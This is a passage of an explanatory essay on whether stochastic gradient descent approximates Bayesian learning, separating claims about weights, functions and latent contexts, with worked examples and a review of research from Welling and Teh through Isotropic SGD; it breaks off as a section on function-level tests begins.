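# Does stochastic gradient descent approximate Bayesian learning, and what would follow for how language models learn distinct contexts?

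## Bayesian learning, stochastic gradient descent and the claim that joins them

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the procedure used to train most neural networks. It starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the network's error on a small random batch of examples. Bayesian learning is an older idea that takes far more computation. A Bayesian learner keeps every hypothesis that might explain the data, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. Many researchers suspect that SGD ends up with roughly the same result as Bayesian learning, even though the two seem to have little in common.

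The suspicion matters for language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The same model can continue a legal contract, a teenager's diary or a villain's monologue, each in its own style. If training approximates Bayesian learning, a simple explanation is that the model learns a range of possible authors and settings, then uses the prompt as evidence about which of them produced the text. That explanation could be right even if SGD is nothing like a Bayesian learner. Explaining why requires some definitions and one short proof.

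### What a Bayesian learner does

The *prior* is the probability that a learner gives to a hypothesis before seeing any data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Multiply the two, rescale so that the results add up to one, and you have the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the data:

$$P(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(h)\,P(\text{data} \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(\text{data} \mid h')}$$

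The prior matters most when several hypotheses fit the data equally well. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) ask for the next number after 1, 2, 3, 4. Counting gives 5. The polynomial $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$ also fits the first four numbers exactly, but it gives 29. Since both rules fit the data, 5 is the better answer only under a prior that favours simple rules. The same problem arises constantly with large neural networks. They often have many more weights than training examples, and a great many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly.

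A Bayesian predicts by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability, rather than by using only the most likely hypothesis. This average is called the *posterior predictive*.

Suppose a corpus comes from two sources, A and B, and its documents are not labeled by source. Source A produced 90% of the documents and emits the token x with probability 0.2 at every position. Source B produced the other 10% and emits x with probability 0.8. Given a new document that opens with three x's, the task is to infer which source produced it and predict the next token.

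For A, prior times likelihood is 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072. For B it is 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512. B's share of the total is 0.0512 / 0.0584, or about 0.88. The probability that the next token is x is therefore 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 0.73. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the run:

| Opening of the document | Probability that B wrote it | Probability that x comes next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.26 |
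| x | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| x x | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| x x x | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| x x x x | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Each x multiplies the odds in favour of B by four, and each other token divides them by four. The order of the tokens makes no difference, and an x followed by a different token returns the reader to her starting point of 0.26.

### What SGD does

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does. For language models the usual choice is log-loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, write the total loss as an average of contributions $\ell_n(w)$, one for each example $n$, where $w$ stands for the weights. SGD draws a random *batch* of $m$ examples, works out the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the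 gradient), and takes a small step the opposite way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_n(w)$$

The *learning rate* $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step.

The smallest possible model of the two-author corpus has one weight $w$, ignores all preceding tokens, and always gives x the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Under log-loss, its gradient on a batch is $p$ minus the fraction of x's in the batch. Suppose $w$ starts at 0, so $p = 0.5$, and the first batch has four tokens, one of which is x. The gradient is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to −0.025 and $p$ to 0.494. Thousands of such steps bring $p$ close to 0.26, the overall share of x in the corpus, but it keeps fluctuating around that value. The gradient there would be zero only if a batch of four contained 1.04 x's, and a batch can only contain a whole number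 of them. A smaller learning rate or a larger batch reduces the fluctuation.

SGD does not look Bayesian, because it holds one setting of the weights at a time and neither keeps alternatives nor averages over them. Mandt and colleagues point out that if the loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a suitable penalty for weights that are improbable under the prior, the minimum of the loss is the maximum of the posterior. This connection is limited because Bayesian learning needs the whole posterior, and the maximum is only one point of it.

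### Three claims under one name

In March 2026 the alignment researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as RogerDearnaley stated the supporters' position, writing that it is "strongly conjectured (but not yet formally proven)" that SGD, with the right settings, approximates Bayesian learning, and specifically Solomonoff induction over neural algorithms. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian learning in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. No computer can carry it out in full. The Alignment Forum post *proof idea slt to ait* gives an early sketch of an argument that Bayesian learning on neural networks amounts to Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, running time and memory, and that SGD approximates this with less computation.

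That sentence sounds like one claim. It covers at least three, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for the others.

**The weights claim (a).** According to (a), if you train the same network many times, with different random starts and batches, the final weights look like a set of draws from the posterior over weights. The idea comes from the jitter in the one-weight model. With a constant learning rate, SGD moves toward an optimum and then bounces around it. Mandt and colleagues show how to tune SGD so that the bouncing approximates a posterior, given four assumptions about the noise and the shape of the loss near a minimum. Nine years later, the general case is still unsettled, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) call it a "long-standing open question" in *Almost Bayesian*. They argue that the local steady state of SGD, if there is one, is effectively a tempered posterior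 (one that counts evidence more or less heavily than Bayes' rule does), adjusted for which regions of weights SGD can reach.

According to **the functions claim (b)**, SGD finds each function about as often as Bayesian sampling would. Many settings of the weights make a network compute the same function, and the *parameter-function map* takes each setting to the function it computes. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses this map to define a function's prior as the probability of getting it by drawing the weights at random. The posterior is the distribution of functions that remains after discarding every draw that makes a mistake on the training set. Mingard and colleagues report a close correlation between this posterior and how often SGD finds each function, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size and learning rate. Their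 networks were classifiers trained on modest datasets, such as film reviews and images of digits, and were very different from language models.

According to **the contexts claim (c)**, a trained language model with fixed weights predicts the rest of a text from its beginning as a Bayesian would who does not know which *latent context* produced the text. A latent context is the unstated author, genre or setting that makes some continuations more likely than others. After three x's, a model that predicts this way gives another x a probability of 0.73.

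The word "posterior" refers to something different each time:

| | Weights (a) | Functions (b) | Contexts (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | settings of the weights | functions the network can compute | sources of a text |
| Prior | a distribution over weights before training | share of random weight settings that yield the function | share of the corpus that each source wrote |
| Evidence | the training set | the training set | the prompt |
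| Where to look | final weights across many runs | functions found across many runs | predictions of a single model |

Claim (a) implies (b), because applying the parameter-function map to draws from the posterior over weights gives draws from the posterior over functions. But (b) does not imply (a), because SGD might always stop in one small region of the weight settings that compute a given function, without changing how often it finds each function.

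Even if (a) held exactly, one training run would give only one draw from the posterior, whereas a Bayesian predicts with the average over all draws. Getting that average from SGD would require training many networks and averaging their outputs. Under claim (c), the averaging happens inside one network and is over different hypotheses.

### Why the contexts claim does not need SGD

Let $P(s)$ be the share of documents that source $s$ writes, and $P(d \mid s)$ the probability that $s$ writes document $d$. Across all sources a document then has probability $P(d) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(d \mid s)$. Let $q(d)$ be the probability that the model gives to the document, which is the product of its token-by-token predictions. The average log-loss, or *cross-entropy*, is

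$$L(q) = -\sum_s P(s) \sum_d P(d \mid s) \log q(d) = -\sum_d P(d) \log q(d).$$

The identity of the source has already dropped out. Now split the sum:

$$L(q) = -\sum_d P(d)\log P(d) \;+\; \sum_d P(d) \log \frac{P(d)}{q(d)}.$$

The left-hand term does not depend on the model. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = P$. So the model with the lowest possible loss gives every document its true probability under the mixture. To get its prediction for the next token $x_t$ after a history $x_{<t}$, divide the probability of the longer text by that of the shorter one:

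$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_s P(s)\,P(x_{<t} \mid s)\,P(x_t \mid s, x_{<t})}{P(x_{<t})} = \sum_s P(s \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid s, x_{<t}).$$

That is the posterior predictive over sources, as (c) requires. Ortega and colleagues give this derivation for sequences. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves the matching result for a network that receives a small labelled dataset and predicts the label of a new point.

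No step involves SGD, a learning rate or a batch, and any method that reaches the minimum works. For short documents, one could skip neural networks and list every possible history in a table, with how often x followed it in the corpus. The corpus fully determines this table. A posterior would still have some spread over weights and functions, but the table has none, so (a) and (b) are false of it. With a large enough corpus, its predictions come as close to (c) as you like.

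The reverse can also happen. Suppose we draw the weight of the earlier one-weight model, which ignores what came before, from the exact posterior. Then (a) and (b) are true by construction, but the model still outputs 0.26 after three x's because it cannot use them.

That failure points to the main condition on the proof, which is that the model must be able to represent the mixture and its memory must hold whatever the history reveals about the source. How far a real network falls short of this because of its limited capacity has to be tested. In small cases with a known right answer, trained networks come close. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 20 memory cells to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long. An ideal predictor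 of such a coin needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. The possible pairs of counts form a grid, and the trained network's memory states formed almost the same grid. They add that runs from different random seeds can produce different internal mechanisms, so good prediction does not determine the weights.

Müller and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on datasets drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves for which the exact posterior predictive has a formula. The network's averages and confidence bands were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they came closer as the number of training datasets grew. Both experiments support (c) in cases where the experimenters built the sources themselves, but they provide no evidence about (a) or (b).

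### What one set of weights has to do

A language model uses the same weights for every author. In the two-author corpus, it has to reproduce every row of the first table, along with all the mixed histories, by computing from the text something equivalent to the number of x's minus the number of other tokens. This is *in-context learning*, in which the prompt changes the predictions while the weights stay fixed.

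After three x's, a model that ignores the history and answers 0.26 loses on average 0.47 nats more than the ideal predictor (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). A model that decides the author is B and answers 0.80 loses only 0.016 nats more than the ideal, and only 6% of documents open with three x's. The loss therefore penalizes ignoring the context about thirty times as heavily here as failing to average over authors correctly. A network whose training stops short of the minimum could plausibly learn to guess the author well without learning to stay uncertain about the guess.

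*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a bound on how much the ideal predictor, the Bayesian mixture, loses by being uncertain about the source. Compared with a predictor that had the right source from the start, it loses at most $\log(1/P(s))$ in total, however long the document runs. That is 3.3 bits for source B and about 20 bits for an author of one document in a million. In principle, then, a model can predict text from a huge number of rare authors with little extra loss on each.

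### Where the proof stops

The proof uses the true distribution of documents, whereas training uses a finite set of them. The proof's setting is still plausible. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) also averages its loss over documents, and notes that this loss largely resembles the one language models minimise in pretraining. But *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) explains that the exact minimum on a finite training set is the *empirical* distribution, provided the model can represent it. This distribution gives each document the frequency it had in the training set and everything else a probability of zero.

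With only two possible tokens, there are over a million different documents of length 20. A corpus of 1,000 documents covers under a tenth of one percent of them, and a model that exactly minimised the training loss would memorise those and treat all the others as impossible. No Bayesian uncertain about the author would predict that way. So (c) holds for real models only if something keeps training away from the memorised solution and near the true mixture. Limited capacity, early stopping or a built-in preference for simple functions might do this, and (b) describes a preference of that kind. Minimising the loss is enough to give (c) when data is unlimited, but with a real corpus (c) also depends on some fact about networks or how people train them, and the conjecture about SGD is one candidate for that fact.

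Unfamiliar prompts raise the same difficulty. If a prompt has probability zero under every source, the posterior predictive is undefined and the proof does not constrain the model's answer.

Claim (c) is close to a theorem if it is only about predictions, but the claim that a language model internally represents authors and characters and infers which one is present goes well beyond that theorem and needs separate evidence. The same mixture can be divided into sources in different ways. One can split source A into two identical authors, or merge A and B into one, without changing $P(d)$ or any of the predictions. A model that outputs 0.73 has therefore matched the mixture, but it need not contain anything that corresponds to "probably B". *Position* (2025) makes this point about networks of the kind that Müller and colleagues introduced, which approximate the posterior predictive directly,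 without constructing a posterior over the hidden variables.

### What would count against each version

Without the proviso about the right settings, (a) is false even in the case mathematically most favourable to it. A posterior over weights depends on the prior, the model and the data, but not on a learning rate. Yet in the analysis by Mandt and colleagues, the spread of SGD's weights around a minimum grows in proportion to the learning rate and shrinks as the batch gets larger. With the proviso, the evidence against (a) would be final weights that depend heavily on the starting point, or equally good regions of weights that the posterior favours but SGD never reaches.

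Strong evidence against (b) would be a function that SGD finds often but random draws of the weights almost never produce, or the reverse. If standard cryptography is sound, the reverse must happen for at least one family of functions. A pseudorandom function is a rule with a secret key whose outputs no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. A large enough network can contain such a rule, including its key. A Bayesian learner that checks every setting of the weights needs only enough examples to rule out the wrong keys, and each example rules out about half of those that remain. SGD cannot find the key in any reasonable number of steps, because it would then be a fast algorithm for telling the outputs from coin flips. Supporters of (b) can fairly reply that nobody trains language models on ciphers, but this reply limits (b) to functions that a fast method can find. That is a real concession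 if SGD is supposed to approximate Solomonoff induction.

Testing (c) requires a corpus whose sources are known. One test is to train a model on the two authors and show it three x's. An answer of 0.26 would mean that the model ignores the prompt, and 0.80 would mean that it has settled on B too soon. Another test is to shuffle the history. "x, x, other" and "other, x, x" provide the same evidence, so a model that gives them different continuations has departed from the Bayesian answer. Failing these tests would not disprove the theorem, because the cause would be the size of the network, the amount of data or training that stopped too early. Passing them would be little evidence about SGD, since the lookup table passes too.

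## 2011 to 2019: treating gradient noise as a sampler of weights

Claim (a), that the final weights of many training runs look like draws from the posterior, grew out of an algorithm that deliberately departs from SGD. Statisticians already had ways to draw weights from a posterior, mostly Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods. An MCMC method takes a random walk through the possible weights, spending time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Each step took a lot of computation because it needed a pass over the whole dataset, while an SGD step needs only a small batch. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced a way to take the walk with roughly as much computation as SGD.

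### Noise added on purpose

Their method takes its name from the Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle that slides downhill while molecules knock it about. With $N$ training examples, a batch of $m$ and a step size $\epsilon_t$ that changes over time, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\Big(\nabla \log p(w) + \frac{N}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \log p(x_i \mid w)\Big) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_t).$$

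The bracket estimates the slope of the log posterior. Its first term comes from the prior, and its second from the likelihood of the batch, scaled up to the size of the whole dataset. Without $\eta_t$, the update would be SGD moving toward the maximum of the posterior. $\eta_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance equal to the step size, and it keeps the weights from collapsing onto that maximum.

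The case of a single weight shows why the step size has to shrink. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with variance $v$, centred at zero, and the batch estimate of the slope has variance $V$. Each step pulls the weight toward zero in proportion to its distance, and each step's noise pushes it out again. The two effects balance when the variance of the weight is

$$v \cdot \frac{1 + \epsilon V/4}{1 - \epsilon/(4v)}.$$

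The correct variance is $v$. The numerator is too large because random batches add extra noise, and the denominator is too small because finite steps overshoot. With $v = 1$ and $V = 100$, a step size of 0.04 gives a variance of 2.02, about twice the correct value, while a step size of 0.0004 gives 1.01. Ordinary MCMC would correct the overshoot by testing each step and rejecting some, but each test uses the whole dataset. Welling and Teh leave the test out because rejections become very rare when the steps are small enough.

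The steps must not shrink too fast either. Their sum must be infinite, so that the walk can reach the probable regions from any starting point, while the sum of their squares must be finite. Steps proportional to $1/t$ meet both conditions. But a walk with tiny steps explores slowly, as the paper notes. In the paper's simplest test, with two weights, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks, the method recovered the posterior accurately after 10,000 passes through the data.

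This is a real Bayesian sampler, but it is poor evidence for (a), because Welling and Teh added the noise that does the sampling, and their method works by making SGD's own noise negligible. It raised the question of whether SGD's own noise could do the sampling alone.

### Letting the batches supply the noise

Mandt and colleagues dropped the added noise and held the learning rate constant. Their result is easiest to follow with one weight and a minimum at $w = 0$.

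Near the minimum, the average loss per example is about $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. The gradient on a batch is then $aw$ plus noise of variance $c/m$, where $c$ is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. One SGD step turns $w$ into $(1-\epsilon a)w$ minus $\epsilon$ times the noise. Once the jitter has settled down, a step leaves the variance $s$ of the weight unchanged:

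$$s = (1-\epsilon a)^2 s + \epsilon^2 \frac{c}{m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \approx \frac{\epsilon c}{2am} \text{ for small } \epsilon.$$

The posterior has its own variance. The loss here is minus the log posterior divided by $N$, so the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}Naw^2)$, with variance $1/(Na)$. Setting the two variances equal gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{2m}{Nc}.$$

The curvature cancels because a sharper minimum narrows SGD's jitter and the posterior by the same factor. If $c = 1$, the learning rate is $2m/N$. For 60,000 examples and batches of 32, that is 64/60,000, or about 0.001. With the same data and batch size, a learning rate of 0.1 would make the variance about 94 times too large. SGD would still sample a tempered posterior, but a very hot one, which gives the evidence about 1/94 of its weight under Bayes' rule.

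With many weights the curvature becomes a matrix $A$ and the noise variance a matrix $C$, which also records how the noise on one weight goes along with the noise on another. For small steps, SGD approximates a continuous process,

$$dw = -\epsilon A w\,dt + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{m}}\,B\,dW, \qquad BB^\top = C,$$

where $dW$ stands for independent random kicks. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk on a spring. Its long-run distribution is Gaussian, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of that distribution satisfies

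$$\Sigma A + A \Sigma = \frac{\epsilon}{m}\, C.$$

The posterior's covariance is $A^{-1}/N$. A single learning rate usually cannot make the two equal, so Mandt and colleagues look for the rate that brings the KL divergence between them as low as possible. For two Gaussians with the same centre and $D$ weights, the divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(N\,\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma) - \log|NA| - \log|\Sigma| - D\big).$$

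Two terms depend on the learning rate. Taking the trace of the equation for $\Sigma$ gives $\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma) = \frac{\epsilon}{2m}\mathrm{Tr}(C)$. And since $\Sigma$ is proportional to $\epsilon/m$, $\log|\Sigma|$ equals $D\log(\epsilon/m)$ plus a constant. Minimising over $\epsilon/m$ then yields

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{2m}{N}\cdot\frac{D}{\mathrm{Tr}(C)}.$$

$\mathrm{Tr}(C)/D$ is the average noise variance per weight, so the rate is $2m/N$ whenever that average is 1.

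Even the best learning rate may approximate the posterior poorly. Substituting the posterior's covariance into the equation for $\Sigma$ shows that the match can be exact only if $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. This means the noise must be *isotropic*, equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between weights.

Statistical theory suggests a different $C$. If the model with its weights at the minimum generated the data, and there is plenty of data, then the noise covariance equals the curvature, $C = A$. Even in this ideal case, plain SGD gets the shape of the posterior wrong. The solution for $\Sigma$ is $\frac{\epsilon}{2m}$ times the identity, so the variance is the same in every direction, whereas the posterior is wide in the flat directions and narrow in the steep ones. For two weights with curvatures 1 and 100, the best learning rate gives the first about a fiftieth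 of the variance it should have and the second about twice what it should have.

Mandt and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to average the weights SGD visits during a pass through the data. In the ideal case, this average has approximately the posterior's covariance, and they argue that no method using only batch gradients can produce independent draws faster than about one per pass. The second is to replace the learning rate with a *preconditioner*, a matrix that scales each step differently in different directions. Under their assumptions, the preconditioner $\frac{2m}{N}C^{-1}$ gives the exact posterior.

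They tested the preconditioner on linear and logistic regression, with between 3 and 11 input features. These are the KL divergences from the posterior, where zero would be an exact match:

| Method | Wine ratings | Skin detection | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best single learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, one rate per weight | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
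| Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |

The covariance of SGD's weights closely matched the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck prediction, so the theory describes SGD well on these problems. The top row, however, shows that even on an easy problem, a protein dataset with eight features, SGD at its best learning rate is far from the posterior. The full preconditioner fixes this, but it has $D^2$ entries, or a trillion for a network with a million weights.

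The derivation rests on four assumptions:

1. The noise in a batch gradient is Gaussian. The central limit theorem is the usual reason for thinking so, since a batch gradient averages many independent contributions.
2. The covariance of the noise stays the same throughout the region in which the weights wander.
3. The steps are small enough for the continuous process to stand in for the discrete one.
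4. The weights stay in a region where the loss is close to a quadratic bowl that curves upward in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues also assume that the noise acts in every direction and that SGD has settled near one minimum. They acknowledge that their assumptions often fail early in training, while SGD is still moving toward a minimum, and that little can be said in general about this phase.

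### Which minimum SGD ends up in

A neural network has a great many minima. For (a) to hold, SGD must also arrive in each of them about as often as the posterior would. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, approached this through the *Bayesian evidence*, the probability that a model gives to the training data after averaging over the prior. The share of the evidence that comes from around one minimum $w_0$ is approximately

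$$\exp\Big\{-\Big(J(w_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $J(w_0)$ is the total loss at the minimum, including the penalty from the prior, the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures in each direction, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a Gaussian prior. The evidence is therefore higher for deeper minima and for wider ones. Suppose one minimum has a total loss 2 nats lower than another but is four times as sharply curved in each of ten directions. The lower loss raises its log evidence by 2 nats, but the sharper curvature reduces it by 6.9, so the evidence for the wider minimum is about 140 times as large.

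An exact posterior sampler lands in each basin with a probability proportional to the basin's evidence. Smith and Le show that SGD would do something similar if its noise were isotropic and constant. It would then follow the Langevin equation at a temperature proportional to what they call the *noise scale*,

$$g = \epsilon\Big(\frac{N}{m} - 1\Big) \approx \frac{\epsilon N}{m}.$$

In the one-weight case the temperature is $gc/2$, and setting it to 1 recovers the learning rate $2m/(Nc)$. Smith and Le know that batch noise is not isotropic, but they propose that it acts much as isotropic noise would in practice, based on earlier experiments in which small batches drove SGD away from sharp minima.

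They predicted that test accuracy would peak at an intermediate noise scale, because SGD settles in sharp minima when there is too little noise and cannot stay in the deep ones when there is too much. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a learning rate of 1.0. Test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size, and the network could not train at all with batches smaller than about ten images. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000 images. It also followed the predicted rule for momentum, a variant of SGD that carries part of each step over into the next.

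These results are good evidence that learning rate, batch size and dataset size act through a single combination, the noise scale, as they do in the stochastic equation. I am more hesitant to count the results as evidence for a posterior, for a reason given in the paper's appendix.

The main experiments used no penalty on the weights ($\lambda = 0$), and the formula for the evidence breaks down at that value. When Smith and Le put a penalty back in, the gap between small and large batches shrank considerably. They could not compute the evidence for the network itself, but they did compute it for logistic regression on 800 images of zeros and ones, where it closely tracked the loss on new images. That model has only one minimum, so the result can't show whether SGD favors some minima over others.

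### Noise that differs by direction

Batch noise cannot be isotropic in a network with more weights than training examples. The noise covariance comes from the gradients of $N$ examples, so the noise can span at most $N-1$ directions. If a network with ten million weights trains on 60,000 images, the noise spans at most 0.6% of the directions in weight space. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, measured the noise covariance in real networks and found that its rank was about 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights.

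In their analysis of how such noise affects training, SGD minimises the kind of quantity that Bayesians minimise when they approximate a posterior, namely the average of some potential minus a term that rewards spread. But the potential equals the training loss only if the noise is isotropic. Otherwise SGD performs approximate Bayesian inference for a different loss from the one whose gradients it follows.

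The weights can also circulate around the minimum rather than just jitter at random. Suppose two weights have curvatures 1 and 3, and the noise always pushes both by the same amount in the same direction. Solving the equation for $\Sigma$ gives a correlation of 0.87 between the weights, where the posterior has none. The weights also flow steadily around the minimum on average, completing a loop about every $3.6/\epsilon$ steps, while their distribution keeps the same shape. In a quadratic bowl, such a flow occurs whenever the main axes of the noise don't line up with those of the curvature.

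Chaudhari and Soatto argue that deep networks do this on a large scale, and that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops, or *limit cycles*. Their empirical evidence comes from only one small network, trained on MNIST. If its weights were just jittering at random, successive changes would show no pattern over time, but the frequency spectrum and autocorrelation of the weights both suggested slow, persistent movement. Slow drift along a nearly flat valley could look much the same. Their proofs also assume Gaussian noise and a unique steady state. The mismatch between the potential and the loss is better supported, since it follows from the anisotropy alone and doesn't depend on the loops.

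### Noise with heavy tails

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, questioned the assumption that gradient noise is Gaussian. The central limit theorem requires the contributions being summed to have finite variance. When the variance is infinite, sums converge to a wider family, the *α-stable distributions*, in which extreme values are far more common. The *tail index* α is at most 2, the Gaussian case, and lower values mean heavier tails.

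Heavy-tailed noise would change which minima SGD spends most of its time in. Gaussian noise moves the weights up the side of a basin in small steps, so the time to escape grows exponentially with the basin's depth. Heavy-tailed noise occasionally moves them out in a single jump, and in the limit of weak noise the time to escape depends on the basin's width and hardly at all on its depth. Suppose there are two basins in one dimension, one twice as wide as the other but with a total loss 5 nats higher. The posterior puts about 74 times as much probability on the deep, narrow basin. With α = 1.1, SGD would spend about twice as long in the wide one. If the tails are that heavy, the share of time SGD spends in each minimum over a long run doesn't match the posterior at any temperature.

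Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the tail index α for fully connected networks of many sizes and for AlexNet, an image classifier, on MNIST and two sets of small colour photographs. All the estimates were far below 2. They were between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks on one of the photograph sets, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for the larger versions of AlexNet. Bigger batches ought to make the noise more Gaussian, but they barely changed the estimates. A longer version of the paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also proves that SGD's rate of local convergence depends on the tail index, under certain assumptions.

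A weakness of these estimates is that they assume the noise has the same scale on every weight. The method pools the noise on all the weights into one list and compares the typical size of single entries with that of sums of many entries. Suppose the noise on every weight is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for a tenth of the weights and 0.01 for the rest. If each sum has 10,000 entries and mixes both kinds, the estimate is about 1.2. Larger batches would shrink all the noise by the same factor and barely change the estimate. So noise of very unequal strength, which Chaudhari and Soatto had already reported, could produce much of the pattern without heavy tails.

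Smith and Le had followed the gradient of one weight in their network's output layer across batches, just after random initialisation. Its distribution had two peaks for single images but was already close to Gaussian for batches of 30. One weight at one moment is weak evidence, but it is the right kind of measurement for the central limit theorem, which concerns a given weight across batches. A finite training set also has finitely many gradients at any setting of the weights, so the variance there cannot be infinite. The α-stable model is therefore at most an approximation over some range of gradient sizes.

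Şimşekli and colleagues also raise an objection that does not depend on the tails. Results about the long-run distribution apply only once SGD has run long enough to reach it, and for Langevin-type methods the required number of steps often grows exponentially with the number of weights. These methods get close to the nearest minimum fairly quickly but may then take an extremely long time to leave it. Real training runs are far too short for that, so where they end depends on the starting point and the early steps, and may depend little on the evidence for each basin.

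### Minima that are not bowls

The quadratic bowl is an even worse fit. Şimşekli and colleagues cite earlier measurements of networks with a loss near zero, in which the loss had almost no curvature in many directions. Some flatness is exact, because in a network whose units output either zero or their input, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the function the network computes.

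With zero curvature, the posterior variance $1/(Na)$ is infinite unless the prior or higher-order terms in the loss limit it. Very low curvature is nearly as bad in practice, because the jitter takes about $1/(\epsilon a)$ steps to reach its long-run spread. For a curvature of one millionth and a learning rate of 0.001, that is a billion steps.

The assumption that gradient noise is constant also fails when a network fits every training example so well that each example's gradient vanishes. The batch noise then vanishes too and SGD stops moving, even though the posterior around that point still has a width. Work from 2023 onward replaces the bowl-shaped approximation of the loss with a theory built for flat directions.

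### Repairing SGD

*Isotropic SGD* (Franzese, Candela and colleagues, 2020) evens out the gradient noise by adding more only where the batches do not supply enough. Once the total noise is the same for every weight in a layer, the method uses a fixed learning rate for that layer, inversely proportional to the total. Langevin dynamics instead adds enough noise to make the batch noise negligible, while the preconditioner of Mandt and colleagues has to invert the batch noise's covariance, which is unworkable when most directions have almost no noise.

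In the two-weight example, the batches push both weights the same way, with variance 1 for each. Adding noise that pushes them in opposite directions, also with variance 1 for each, makes the total noise isotropic, with variance 2 for each weight. This removes both the circulation and the correlation between the weights.

Franzese and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method samples the true posterior without a vanishing learning rate or a quadratic loss. This version needs the exact noise covariance at every point and computation that grows as the cube of the number of weights, so the practical version uses estimated variances. They report accuracy and uncertainty estimates competitive with the best samplers of the time. The guarantee applies only to the long run, and the proof assumes Gaussian batch noise.

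This is a sensible way to build a sampler, but as support for (a) it has the same defect as Langevin dynamics, because the algorithm that samples the posterior is no longer the one people use to train networks.

### What this left of the weights claim

By 2020 there was no good argument left for the strong form of (a), that ordinary SGD draws weights from the true posterior, in deep networks. The claim holds near a single quadratic minimum if the gradient noise is Gaussian and isotropic and the learning rate has one particular value. Chaudhari and Soatto's measurements show that the noise was not isotropic in the networks they studied, and the counting argument shows that it can't be isotropic in any network with many more weights than examples.

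Ordinary training departs further from posterior sampling. People usually lower the learning rate toward zero as training goes on, and in the formula of Mandt and colleagues this shrinks the spread of the weights around the minimum to zero, while the posterior keeps its width. The correction with one rate per weight divides each step by the variance of the noise. Adam and its relatives divide by something closer to the square root of that variance, so they do not supply the missing preconditioner. Even the correct version left a divergence of 678 on the protein data.

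A weaker form of the claim survived. SGD's noise acts somewhat like a temperature, set by $\epsilon N/m$. In Smith and Le's experiments, a moderate amount of noise improved accuracy on new images, as a preference for wide minima would. These findings fit a tempered and distorted posterior, which is roughly where Hennick and De Baerdemacker's 2026 work starts. They also fit many other processes that favour wide minima for other reasons.

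These objections all concern the distribution of weights, so they do not settle claim (b), which is about functions. Some researchers began to test that claim directly in 2018.

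## 2018 to 2025: comparing the functions that training finds

To test claim (b), that SGD finds each function about as often as Bayesian sampling would, researchers need to know what function the trained network computes and how often a network with random weights would compute the same one. They don't need to know where in weight space SGD ends up. This removes some of the trouble with flat directions, because moving along many of them doesn't change the function. But even a small network can compute too many functions to count, so researchers have had to study problems small enough for counting to be feasible.

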